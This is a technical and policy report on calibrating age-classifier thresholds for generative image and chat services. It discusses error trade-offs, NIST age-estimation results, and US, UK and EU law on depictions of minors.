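# Setting decision thresholds for age classifiers that gate the output of generative models

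## What an age gate on a generative model does and the two errors it makes

An age gate is a rule that allows or blocks something according to an estimate of someone's age. Shop assistants and door staff have long done this by eye. Companies that offer generative models (programs that learn from examples to produce new text, images, audio or video) now do it with software, because some pictures are acceptable only if everyone in them is an adult, and some outputs are acceptable only if the person asking is an adult. The software's estimates are often wrong by years, so the company has to decide how old a person must appear before the gate allows the output.

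Suppose a designer asks an image model for a poster of a 23-year-old woman at a casino table, and the provider allows only adults in gambling scenes. Most viewers would put the woman in the resulting picture in her early twenties, though she could pass for 17. Before the designer sees the picture, a second program estimates her age at 21.4, and the provider has to decide whether that is high enough to release the picture.

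That second program is a classifier, software trained on many examples with known answers to sort inputs into categories (here "adult" and "minor"). A classifier usually computes a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. In the casino case, the score is an age in years. For the same score, a threshold of 18 releases the picture and a threshold of 25 holds it back.

Some age classifiers give only a yes or no, while others estimate an age that is then compared with the age limit. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested both designs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the continuing test of such software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The yes/no classifiers did no better than the numeric estimates. This is convenient for providers, who can change the threshold on a numeric estimate without retraining the classifier.

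The cut is rarely set at the legal age. UK shops that sell alcohol use a policy called Challenge 25: anyone who looks under 25 must prove they are at least 18. The legal age (L) is 18, the challenge age (T) is 25, and the seven-year gap is the buffer. Online gates use the same idea. In its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, tells providers who estimate age to use a challenge age. For example, if tests show a serious risk that 17-year-olds will be judged seven years too old, at 24, the cut goes to 25. (Ofcom calls this an eight-year buffer, which is correct only if one counts from 17.) Anyone estimated to be below the challenge age goes on to a fallback check, such as an identity document.

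### Where a gate can sit

A provider can put a gate on the prompt, an uploaded photo, the finished output or the user's account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a product that uses the first three. A language model checks the request against policy before the image model receives it. A monitoring model then examines all text and images going into the image model, and the finished picture before the user sees it. These checks enforce all of the company's image policies, including those on age.

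A classifier has different information to work with when it checks the prompt, an uploaded photo or the output. A prompt contains only words, and a request for a woman of 23 does not guarantee a face that looks 23. An uploaded photo may show a real person with a real date of birth. Only the output check can judge what the user would receive. Each check misses cases that another catches. In one adversarial test in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, the prompt check caught 77% of the policy-violating images and the image check caught 87%.

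Providers can also avoid estimating age. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploads of any image containing a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. Such a rule applies regardless of the person's age, so it also turns away many harmless photos.

Google has left part of the choice to developers. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three values for its Imagen image models: people of all ages, adults only, or no people. The adults-only value filters out images of children, according to Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel*, a reference page for app developers. Google has since deprecated Imagen in favour of its Gemini image models. For its video model Veo, Google Cloud documents a "Child" filter category, which rejects requests to depict children unless the developer has chosen the all-ages setting and Google has allowlisted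 the project.

All of these are depicted-person gates, which check the age of the person in the picture. A gate on the account is a user gate, which checks the age of the person making the request. The two gates can require different outcomes for the same request. If a 40-year-old man asks for a picture of a 15-year-old at the casino table, the user gate should open and the depicted-person gate should stay shut. If a 15-year-old asks for a picture of a pensioner at the same table, and the service reserves gambling scenes for adult users, the depicted-person gate should open and the user gate should stay shut.

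User gates already operate at large scale outside generative AI. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million completed checks between July and December 2025 at 32 pornography, social media and dating services. Some services check age on entry, some only before particular content, and some at a trigger point. Ofcom also found that some services had not applied a challenge age.

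Under UK law, Ofcom treats a generative tool designed to produce pornography as subject to user age checks. A general tool that could produce it can stay outside those particular duties if its safeguards actually prevent such output. Ofcom suggests prompt blockers and output classifiers, and says providers cannot rely on a ban in the terms of service. A provider may therefore end up choosing between checking users' ages and filtering the tool's output.

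A mistake at the user gate can also affect more requests than a mistake at the depicted-person gate, which releases a single image. A service may store the user gate's result with the account, and a mistake at sign-up then applies to every later request until the user is checked again. Ofcom thinks many services store the result, since the number of checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined.

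### Two errors with confusing names

Either gate can make two errors. It can treat a minor as an adult, which is a missed minor, or treat an adult as a minor, which is a false rejection. The miss rate is the fraction of minors reaching the gate who are missed, and the false-rejection rate is the fraction of adults reaching it who are wrongly rejected. Each rate has its own denominator, so a gate can do very well on one and badly on the other.

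These errors are usually called "false positives" and "false negatives", but the terms are easy to confuse because which is which depends on what the test is looking for. Hanaoka and colleagues count a pass as the positive result, so a minor who gets through is a false positive. In the glossary of Ofcom's guidance, "under 18" is the positive result, so the same minor is a false negative. Content moderators generally use "positive" for a violation found, so their false positive is harmless content that a filter blocked.

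| What happened | Term used here | NIST | Ofcom | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate treats a minor as an adult | missed minor | false positive | false negative | false negative |
| Gate treats an adult as a minor | false rejection | false negative | false positive | false positive |

A vendor who advertises a "false positive rate of 1%" could mean that one minor in a hundred gets in or that one adult in a hundred gets turned away. The rest of this report uses "missed minor" for the first error and "false rejection" for the second. It uses "false positive" and "false negative" only when it names who is using the term.

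### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Ten invented cases show how the gate works. Each has a known correct age and a classifier's estimate. The gate lets a case through if the estimate is at or above the challenge age. The legal age is 18.

| Case | Correct age | Estimate | T = 18 | T = 21 | T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | held | held | held |
| B | 14 | 16 | held | held | held |
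| C | 16 | 19 | **missed minor** | held | held |
| D | 17 | 17 | held | held | held |
| E | 17 | 22 | **missed minor** | **missed minor** | held |
| F | 18 | 20 | released | **false rejection** | **false rejection** |
| G | 19 | 17 | **false rejection** | **false rejection** | **false rejection** |
| H | 21 | 24 | released | released | **false rejection** |
| I | 24 | 27 | released | released | released |
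| J | 45 | 41 | released | released | released |

With the threshold at 18, the gate misses two of the five minors and rejects one of the five adults. At 21 it misses one minor and rejects two adults. At 25 it misses no minors and rejects three adults. Each setting gets three of the ten verdicts wrong, so all three have an accuracy of 70%, and accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them.

In real data the two errors will not trade one for one as they do here, but raising the challenge age can still only reduce missed minors and add false rejections, because a gate set at 25 holds every case it would hold at 21. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier. How many false rejections a provider should accept to avoid one missed minor depends on how much harm each error does, which the table does not show.

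In Case F, the classifier guessed two years too high, but a gate at 21 still rejected the 18-year-old. With a buffer in place, even a perfect estimator would reject every adult between the legal age and the challenge age. Hanaoka and colleagues count these rejections as full errors, even though adults in this range might be told to expect a second check. They reason that a challenge policy exists only because the technology is imperfect. Their reasoning seems right for a depicted-person gate too, and perhaps more so, because a synthetic woman who looks 20 has no passport to show, unlike a real 20-year-old visiting a website.

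The most common summary of a classifier's quality is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true age, ignoring its direction:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

In the table the gaps add up to 25 years over ten cases, so the MAE is 2.5 years. MAE doesn't show whether an error changes the gate's decision. Case J is off by four years without affecting the outcome, whereas case G is off by two and the gate rejects an adult at every setting. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that MAE is the wrong measure for age checks because it doesn't show how many estimates are large overestimates, and overestimates let minors through. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) also lists the mean error, which keeps the plus and minus signs. It is +1.3 years here, so this classifier tends to overestimate age.

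The table is also unrealistic because five of its ten cases involve minors. The number of people affected by each error depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases reaching the gate that really involve a minor. At a challenge age of 21, the table's miss rate is 20% and its false-rejection rate is 40%. If a gate with these rates checked 10,000 pictures and half showed minors, it would miss 1,000 minors and reject 2,000 adults. If 1% showed minors, it would miss 20 minors and reject 3,960 adults.

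Base rates are hard to observe directly because a provider sees the gate's verdicts, not users' true ages. Among the pornography services in Ofcom's sample, the share of checked users whom the gate judged old enough ranged from 44% to 96%. Ofcom attributes this variation partly to how well the checks work and partly to which users visit and where in the service the check sits, so a rate measured at one service may not apply to another.

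### Why the trouble gathers near the legal age

A classifier that errs by two or three years will almost never confuse a 9-year-old with a 45-year-old. But it can confuse a 17-year-old with a 19-year-old, because its ordinary error is as large as the gap between their ages. Nearly all the hard cases therefore involve people within a few years of the age limit.

In NIST's results, minors closer to 18 were more likely to pass. With a challenge age of 25, one algorithm that Hanaoka and colleagues tested passed about 2% of 14-year-olds and about 10% of 17-year-olds. The buffer gives both groups some protection, but it protects 17-year-olds less because the algorithm has to overestimate their age by only eight years to pass them, compared with eleven for 14-year-olds.

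Part of the error is noise. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and the NIST team ran 1,991 of the pictures through its algorithms. The estimates changed by about one to three years on average from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm, even though Kalina had aged by only 1/365 of a year and for much of the period kept to the same model of camera and the same pose. The team also tested a one-minute phone video of a 58-year-old colleague, and NIST reports that the estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame as he changed expression or took off his glasses. This variation is harmless for someone of 58, but for someone whose estimated age is near the threshold, a slightly different frame could reverse the decision.

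Age estimates can also be consistently wrong for the same person. Some people look old or young for their age, and the first algorithms the team tried on Kalina's pictures estimated his age about five years too high, often across all the years he photographed. Nobody knows why. Averaging many frames would reduce the noise but not this kind of error.

More training data near the age cutoff would presumably help, but Guest and colleagues point out that training or testing a classifier at ages 17 and 18 requires photographs of children with known ages. Access to large collections of such photographs is highly restricted.

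## Deciding whose age counts and which legal line applies

In the casino example, the classifier put the woman's age at 21.4. The woman doesn't exist, so 21.4 can only be an estimate of how old she looks. If the designer had instead uploaded a photo of a colleague and asked the model to seat her at the table, 21.4 would be an estimate of the colleague's real age. If the service reserved gambling pictures for adult users and asked the designer for a selfie, 21.4 would be an estimate of the designer's age. A provider has to settle which of these the gate estimates before choosing a threshold, because the legal tests differ and so does the data needed to check the gate.

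### True age and apparent age

When a user edits a photo of a real person, that person may have two true ages, one when the photo was taken and another when it is edited. US federal law counts both. U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter* covers sexual images altered to appear to show an "identifiable minor", meaning a recognisable real person who was under 18 at the time of the editing or whose image as a minor was used to make the picture. A sexual image made from a photo of someone at 15 is therefore covered even if that person is 30 when the photo is edited. Prosecutors do not have to prove who the person is.

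An estimator that judged apparent age perfectly would still let through a 16-year-old who looks 22. Editing can also make the person in the finished picture look older or younger than the person in the upload. A provider that allows such edits needs to check the upload for true age and the output for apparent age, and to hold the request if either seems too low.

A fully synthetic person has only an apparent age, whatever age the prompt asked for. The user and the colleague in the photo each have a true age, but the provider usually doesn't know it.

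### US law on the person shown

Many depicted-person gates enforce only the provider's own policy. Some outside rules also apply, and they don't always set the line at 18. For example, the UK advertising code generally bars gambling ads from giving a significant role to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25. The designer's poster, whose subject is meant to be 23, would break that rule if it ran as a gambling ad in the UK.

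The criminal law on sexual images of minors has the most detailed tests. The US definition covers images made with a real minor and edited images of an identifiable minor. It also covers a computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from" one of a minor. An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual minor.

In 1996 Congress banned images of what "appears to be" a minor. The Supreme Court struck down this ban in 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, to the extent that it covered pictures made without actual minors (Congressional Research Service, *Child Pornography*). In 2003 Congress replaced the wording with the narrower "indistinguishable". The newer test requires both that the person look under 18 and that the picture look like a record of a real person, and an age estimator helps only with the first judgement.

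Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings fall outside the "indistinguishable" standard, but a separate obscenity offence covers them. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1466A. Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, the depiction can be of any kind and the minor does not have to exist. One branch of the offence still uses the words "appears to be", but also requires that the image lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A provider that exempts cartoons from the age gate because they are not photographs would be misreading the law.

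*§ 2252A* of the U.S. Code gives defendants facing most of its charges a defence if everyone in the image was a real adult when it was made. The subject's actual age can therefore provide a defence for a genuine photograph of an adult who looks 16. A second defence applies if no actual minor was used in making the image, unless the image shows an identifiable minor. The text does not address image models whose training data included photographs of real children.

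In the leading case on AI images, prosecutors used the obscenity offence. They charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing images made with Stable Diffusion, and with sending such material to a minor. The government conceded that the images showed no actual child. A district court dismissed the possession charge because an older Supreme Court ruling allows people to possess obscene material in their own homes, but it let the other charges stand. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2026 (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). Its judges had "some concerns" about where the precedents draw the lines, but said that only the Supreme Court could move them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court should now clarify the law.

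The ruling protects private possession at home, so it should not reassure companies that run image services, which produce images and deliver them to other people.

### The UK's predominant impression rule

UK law relies more on appearance. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* covers "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs however they were made. The Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child, meaning someone under 18, if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression despite some adult physical characteristics. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009, in *Part 2 Criminal offences*, applies the same test to images that don't look like photographs.

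The UK and US tests can give different answers for the same picture. Take an edited photo of a real woman of 24 who, in the result, looks 16. In the United States her true age could support a defence under § 2252A. The UK impression rule has no exception for her, and the predominant impression decides how the Act treats the image. (The rule is written for pseudo-photographs, so a genuine, unedited photograph of her is a different matter.)

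The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* changes who can commit an offence but not the age test. It makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program or an online service. The new offence uses the image definitions in the 1978 and 2009 Acts, so the impression rule applies to it too. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. In its factsheet on the Act, the government says that AI images count as pseudo-photographs and that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers in general. It also describes a power for ministers to let approved organisations hold such models for testing.

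Under the same Act, it is not enough that the person in an edited photo is over 18. Since June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people. Providers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. An age gate that correctly passes a picture of a 30-year-old has not checked whether that person consented.

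### The European Union and Germany

The EU is partway through changing its law on sexual images of children. Its 2011 directive already covers images of a person "appearing to be a child", but lets each member state decide whether that includes someone who was in fact 18 or older. The same sexual image of a youthful-looking adult can therefore be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

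In June 2025 the European Parliament voted 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, for its position on a replacement. Its lead negotiator, Jeroen Lenaers, said in Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse* that "Lifelike AI material will be treated the same as real material". Negotiators reached a deal in June 2026. ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, says the new definition clearly covers AI-generated content, including content produced for personal use. This is close to the opposite of the result in *Anderegg*. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* reports that the deal also criminalises AI systems for producing such material.

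WeProtect Global Alliance, another campaign group, expected formal adoption in autumn 2026. Governments would then have three years to change their criminal codes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* (2026). Even on that timetable, national rules could differ until late 2029.

Some countries draw a further line below 18. German law distinguishes children from adolescents at 14, and offences involving children are generally more serious. Halvani's *High-Accurate Age Estimation for Minors* describes an estimator built for that boundary, to help investigators judge the severity of a case. A provider doesn't need this distinction to gate output, since the output is unacceptable whether the minor is under or over 14. An estimator tuned to separate 13-year-olds from 15-year-olds may still be poor at separating 17-year-olds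 from 19-year-olds, so it is worth asking which age line a tool was built for before buying it.

### Which line applies to the user

More age lines apply to users, because the line depends on what the gate protects. Guest and colleagues list decision boundaries at 13, 16, 18 and 21, and another around 25 that is used mainly as a challenge age.

| Legal age | Examples of rules that use it |
|---|---|
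| 13 | US children's privacy law, which protects under-13s; the lowest age at which an EU country may let children consent to data processing themselves |
| 16 | the EU's default age for that consent; the age in the UK debate on restricting social media |
| 18 | access to pornography, including UK services whose generative tools are designed to produce it |
| 21 | buying alcohol in the United States |

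Legislators wrote most of these rules for websites, shops or social networks, so providers of chatbots and image tools have to work out which ones apply to them. In the US, pornography rules often depend on what share of a site is pornographic. The Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 requires age checks where more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. A general chatbot would normally fall far below that share.

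Social media rules may also not cover chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026), the UK's Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act became law in April 2026 without an immediate ban on social media for under-16s, but with a clearer commitment to act. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) says the Act paves the way for a possible ban, with government action expected within months. A minimum age of 16 for social media would not automatically apply to chatbots, whose users mostly talk to software rather than to each other.

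Some newer rules name chatbots. The UK's Crime and Policing Act requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). That duty concerns what the chatbot produces, so it applies whatever the user's age, and restricting access by age can't satisfy it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is closer to a user-age rule. Operators of companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users they know are minors. It is unclear how a classifier's estimate affects whether an operator knows a user is a minor. An estimate of 12 is strong evidence when the user has given no other sign of their age, but an estimate of 19 is weak evidence either way if the classifier is often wrong by three years.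 A provider that stores these estimates should decide in advance which ones it will act on.

EU law also leaves the choice of method open. Guest and colleagues found that the main EU instruments encourage age checks, explicitly or implicitly, but never mention facial age estimation. The provider therefore has to justify both the age line it uses and its method of checking age.

### What this means for calibration

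To count errors at each threshold, as in the ten-case table, a provider needs held-out data, which are examples kept out of training whose correct answers, or labels, are known. The right label is a birth date for a user gate, and the judgement of a panel of ordinary viewers where the legal test is how old someone looks.

Scoring a gate against apparent age instead of birth dates can change its measured error rate. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 photos of real adults aged 18 to 25 and judges that 100 look under 18. If a gate blocks exactly those 100, it has a false-rejection rate of 10% when scored against birth dates but makes no errors when scored against the panel. Blocking those 100 is correct under the UK's impression rule for synthetic images, but at a user gate each block is a false rejection.

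If a test set has 1,000 photos of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 300 of them look adult to the panel, the same gate passes only those 300. Its miss rate is 30% measured against birth dates and zero measured against the panel's judgments. The zero is the relevant figure for synthetic people, but using it for uploads of real people would leave 300 missed minors uncounted.

Halvani's estimator had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.27 years on a dataset with apparent-age labels, so the figure measures how far its estimates were, on average, from people's judgements of age. It isn't comparable with an MAE measured against birth dates, which also reflects the difference between how old people look and how old they are.

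When a panel labels images by age, the provider has to decide how many viewers must say "minor" for that to be the label. Suppose ten viewers guess the age of one synthetic person as 15, 16, 17, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 30. The average is 20 and most viewers guess an adult age, but four guess under 18. Neither the US nor the UK statute specifies a number or percentage of viewers. The provider could label the image "adult" by majority, or "minor" whenever at least three in ten viewers say so. The second rule builds some caution into the labels before anyone adds a buffer. The provider should record which rule it used, because adding a buffer to cautious labels allows for the same uncertainty twice. A later section covers how reliably panels judge age.

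Where the UK rule applies, the panel also needs to see the whole image, because the legal test concerns the impression the whole image conveys, and clothing, build or setting can affect that impression. A facial estimator uses only the face, so labels based on cropped faces will match what the software measures but may differ from what a jury would conclude from the full picture.

A provider with both kinds of gate therefore needs two sets of labels and probably two thresholds, even if it uses one classifier for both. Edited photos need both labels, because the person in the uploaded photo has a true age and the person shown in the output has an apparent age.

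### The dispute over adults who look young

Some adults look 16, and any gate based on appearance will block images of them. Governments have defended appearance tests as a necessary precaution. In its 2001 reply brief to the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the US government noted that state laws had long defined a child partly by looks. It argued that constitutional protection for artistic drawings and written works need not extend to images "virtually indistinguishable" from those of real children. The UK factsheet adds a practical reason, which is that more synthetic abuse material could make real victims harder to identify. On that view, it doesn't matter that a synthetic person is "meant" to be 19, because neither viewers nor police can see the intention.

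The UK government has moved to extend the precaution to real adults. In April 2026 it tabled amendments, announced in *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*, to criminalise possessing or publishing pornography that shows adults pretending to be children. The actors' true ages would not be a defence, because the offence concerns the portrayal.

Opponents argue that such tests deny adults lawful expression and that nobody can tell in advance what the tests prohibit. The Free Speech Coalition challenged the 1996 US law partly on the ground that "appears to be" was too vague for an ordinary person to know what was banned, according to the appeals court opinion on Justia. The panel example above lends this some support, since four in ten viewers would have called the same picture illegal. Adult performers and their audiences also worry about the recent UK measures. DNA Magazine's *The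 UK Just Banned Step-Family Adult Content By One Vote* (2026) warned that LGBTQIA+ creators could be next, though this was the magazine's prediction, not evidence of prosecutions.

Guest and colleagues raise a related concern, that classification errors can lock users out of services they are entitled to use. Someone who looks young faces the same error at every gate that judges age by appearance.

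American law has mostly dealt with real adults who look young by requiring documents. Under the record-keeping section that follows the federal definitions, producers of sexually explicit material must examine an identity document for every real performer, however old the performer looks. This protects both minors who look adult and adults who look like minors, while an appearance test can't protect both. Document checks can't be used for synthetic people, though.

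The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of images. If the image is sexual and the person in it is synthetic, blocking an apparent 16-year-old doesn't deny any real adult the chance to appear in it. It limits the user's creative freedom somewhat, but the user can usually ask for someone who looks clearly older, so the precautionary side seems to have much the better argument. That argument is far weaker when a real 24-year-old woman who looks 16 wants to put her own face on a casino poster, because she can prove her age and refusing her protects no minor.

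The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it leaves a provider free to block more than the law requires. Providers may reasonably do so for sexual outputs while still offering real adults a way to prove their age for everything else. In the UK, though, proof of age may not help with an edited sexual image, because the impression rule applies to the finished picture regardless of the person's actual age.

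## Reading the published error rates of age estimators

Most published error rates for age estimators come from the companies that sell them. The main independent source is the NIST age test, which can measure error against true age because NIST has a birth date, or at least a birth year, for everyone in its photographs. Its results apply fairly directly to a user gate or an uploaded photo of a real person, but less directly to the synthetic woman at the casino table, who has only an apparent age.

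### How the NIST test works

NIST says that developers anywhere in the world can enter its evaluation free of charge, up to once every four months. They submit compiled software, which NIST runs on its own machines without examining how it works. By 28 August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had published results for 33 algorithms from 20 developers. Most of the developers are companies that sell identity or age checks, and two are Czech universities. NIST names each algorithm after its developer and adds a number, so regula-000 comes from Regula Forensics.

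The entries are prototypes, and a company may sell a different version. Error rates can differ a lot between versions. With a challenge age of 25, the 2023 entry from the US company ROC passed 10.3% of 17-year-olds, while its 2024 entry passed 6.8%. A buyer should ask which version produced a quoted result.

NIST uses four large sets of official photographs, about eleven million in all:

| Photo set | Photographs | People | Ages | Source and quality |
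|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | 0–99 | US consulates in Mexico; small images, a minority of them photos of paper prints |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 17–99 | US arrests; mostly sharp and well lit |
| Application | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | 14–98 | US immigration offices; proper lighting, plain background, no glasses |
| Border | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | 14–91 | Webcams at US entry points; faces often turned or too dark |

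The application photos matter most for an age gate. They include minors as young as 14, and NIST selects people born in 34 countries across Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. The mugshots start at age 17 and come with only a year of birth, so the recorded age can be off by almost a year. The border photos are the worst of the four, with an average of 38 pixels between the eyes, compared with 69 in the visa photos.

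In all four sets, people were mostly facing a camera because an official had asked them to. The test doesn't include live sessions in which someone can adjust the camera and try again, nor does it cover disguises, cosmetics or attempts to fool the camera. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a commercial check in which software finds the face, checks that a living person is present, estimates the age and then applies the threshold. NIST doesn't test the check for a living person, so its results cannot show how well a whole product works. NIST also sets no pass mark and doesn't certify anyone, so "tested by NIST" means only that a vendor took part.

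### Average error at ages 18 to 24

For people aged 18 to 24 in the application photos, the mean absolute error (MAE) in the August 2025 results ranged from 2.2 years for regula-000 to 5.9 years for the weakest entry. The median algorithm had an MAE of 3.2 years. These figures change with the photographs, and by different amounts for different algorithms:

| Algorithm | Mugshot | Application | Border | Visa |
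|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| innovatrics-001 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| idemia-002 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| roc-000 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| inbut-000 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |

*MAE in years, ages 18 to 24, NIST results to 28 August 2025.*

On mugshots, roc-000 looks almost as good as the leaders, but on application photos its error is 0.9 to 1.3 years larger than those of the top three. The last entry, from Brno University of Technology, has a respectable error of 2.8 years on mugshots but 10.5 years on visa photos, which a reader could not tell from the mugshot column alone.

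The technology has improved, though not dramatically. In NIST's first test of this kind, in 2014, the best algorithm had an MAE of 4.3 years on the visa photos across all ages. By August 2025 the best MAE on the same photos was 2.6 years. Even the most successful of the newer algorithms came closer to the true age than the 2014 leader on only about two photos in three. Published summaries also go out of date. Rijo's article of September 2026 gives the best error on these photos as 3.08 years, which was the figure in NIST's first report of 2024.

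Errors also vary with age. On visa photos, idemia-001 was off by about 0.9 years on average for 5-year-olds, 2.1 for 14-year-olds, 2.5 for 17-year-olds and 3.1 for 30-year-olds. Faces change quickly in childhood, which presumably makes young children's ages easier to estimate.

A lower age limit is still hard to enforce. Rijo reports that Ofcom thinks current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. This may be because the error is about as large as the gap between those two ages. For idemia-001, the average error in the mid-teens is a little over two years. Ofcom also says that facial estimation is less accurate at younger ages. The idemia-001 error in years is smaller at younger ages, so Ofcom may be referring to how often the software misclassifies people near an age limit such as 16.

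### How many minors pass

The miss rate is more useful to a provider than the average error, especially when a test reports it for each year of age. The table below compares one of the leading algorithms, regula-000, with roc-000, which ranked 19th of 33 on 17-year-olds.

| True age | regula-000, T = 25 | roc-000, T = 25 | regula-000, T = 28 | roc-000, T = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
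| 15 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

*Share of minors passed, application photos, NIST results to 28 August 2025.*

If 1,000 17-year-olds reached a gate set at 25, regula-000 would miss 24 of them and roc-000 would miss 103. Across all 33 algorithms, the miss rate for 17-year-olds ranged from 1.9% to 52%. Depending on the algorithm, a "Challenge 25" rule can therefore stop nearly all 17-year-olds or fewer than half, so it is not a safety standard in itself.

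Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 cuts both algorithms' miss rates for 17-year-olds to between a fifth and a quarter of their previous levels. The middling algorithm at 28 misses about as many 17-year-olds as the leading one at 25 (2.3% and 2.4%). In this example, choosing the better algorithm allows a buffer about three years narrower, which would turn away fewer adults in their mid-twenties.

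The same results also show that these gates barely distinguish between people just below and just above the legal age. With a threshold of 25, regula-000 passes 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 4.0% of 18-year-olds, so it keeps 17-year-olds out mainly by rejecting almost everyone of either age.

Hanaoka and colleagues calculate each published percentage as the plain average of twelve rates, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth. These rates differ widely, as a later section explains, so a service whose users come mostly from one group should expect a rate different from the average. Some of the group rates are also based on very few errors. For 17-year-old men born in East Africa, regula-000 has a rate of 0.3%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. It would be unwise to treat the gap between 0.1% and 0.2% as a real difference between two products.

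The error rate also depends on the mix of ages in the test. With equal numbers of 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds, roc-000 would miss 5.6% of them at a challenge age of 25. If half were 17 and the rest were split evenly among the younger ages, it would miss 7.2%. Hanaoka and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend testing with the mix of ages expected in use. They also publish averages weighted by how likely people of each age are to try to pass the check, which are discussed in the section on weighing the two errors.

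### Why the average error cannot set a threshold

It is tempting to work out the miss rate from the MAE, since vendors quote the MAE so often. The calculation is short. Suppose an estimator's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are unbiased, so that overestimates and underestimates balance. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the errors, is then

σ = MAE × √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 × MAE

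For regula-000, an MAE of 2.2 years gives a spread of about 2.76 years. The average 17-year-old is about 17.5, so the software must overestimate by 7.5 years for that person to reach 25:

7.5 / 2.76 ≈ 2.72 standard deviations

About 0.3% of the values in a normal distribution lie that far above the mean, so that is the predicted miss rate. NIST measured 2.4%, about seven times as high. For roc-000, the same calculation predicts 4.4%, and NIST measured 10.3%.

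Part of the mismatch may come from the sample. The MAE of 2.2 years is for people aged 18 to 24, but the prediction applies it to 17-year-olds. Errors at 17 could be somewhat larger or more skewed in one direction.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and it can be severe near the legal age. Viante-000, from the company Viante.AI, overestimates 17-year-olds by about six years, averaged over NIST's twelve groups, but 30-year-olds by only about two. From its MAE of 5.0 years, one would predict a miss rate of about 12% at a challenge age of 25, but the measured rate was 37%. The software places most 17-year-olds at around 23 on average, so a small further error is enough for them to pass. For regula-000, a bias of about two years at age 17 would raise the predicted miss rate from 0.3% to 2.4%, if the spread of errors stayed the same.

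Bias probably doesn't fully explain regula-000's results, however. Among boys aged 14 to 17, its MAE was only 1.5 years, yet 0.3% of them passed a threshold of 25. If errors with that MAE were normally distributed, well under 0.1% would pass, whatever the bias and even if every boy were about to turn 18. Some of the errors must therefore be much larger than a normal distribution would predict.

A long tail, where a few errors are much larger than the rest, is hard to see in an average. Suppose the estimates for nine in ten 17-year-olds have a spread of 2.2 years, and those for the remaining tenth have a spread of 7.8. The MAE for the whole group is still 2.2 years, but the miss rate at 25 rises to 1.7%, and nearly all the missed minors come from that tenth. They might be people with unusual faces or badly lit photographs. They might also belong to a group that was rare in the training data,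 so mixing groups with different error patterns can create a long tail even if each group's own errors are normal.

Ranking products by MAE can lead a provider to choose the wrong one. On the application photos, innovatrics-001 has a lower MAE than idemia-002 (2.3 years against 2.6), but at a challenge age of 25 it passes 4.8% of 17-year-olds, while idemia-002 passes 1.9%. A provider choosing innovatrics-001 for its lower MAE would miss two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. MAE is still useful for spotting a very poor estimator, but a provider needs measured miss rates by age to choose the threshold.

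### Photo quality and glasses

The miss rates above come from tidy office photographs. On border webcam photos, many algorithms do much worse, as these figures for girls aged 14 to 17 show:

| Algorithm | Application photos | Border photos |
|---|---|---|
| idemia-001 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| regula-000 | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| roc-000 | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| yoti-003 | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| unissey-001 | 12.7% | 10.6% |

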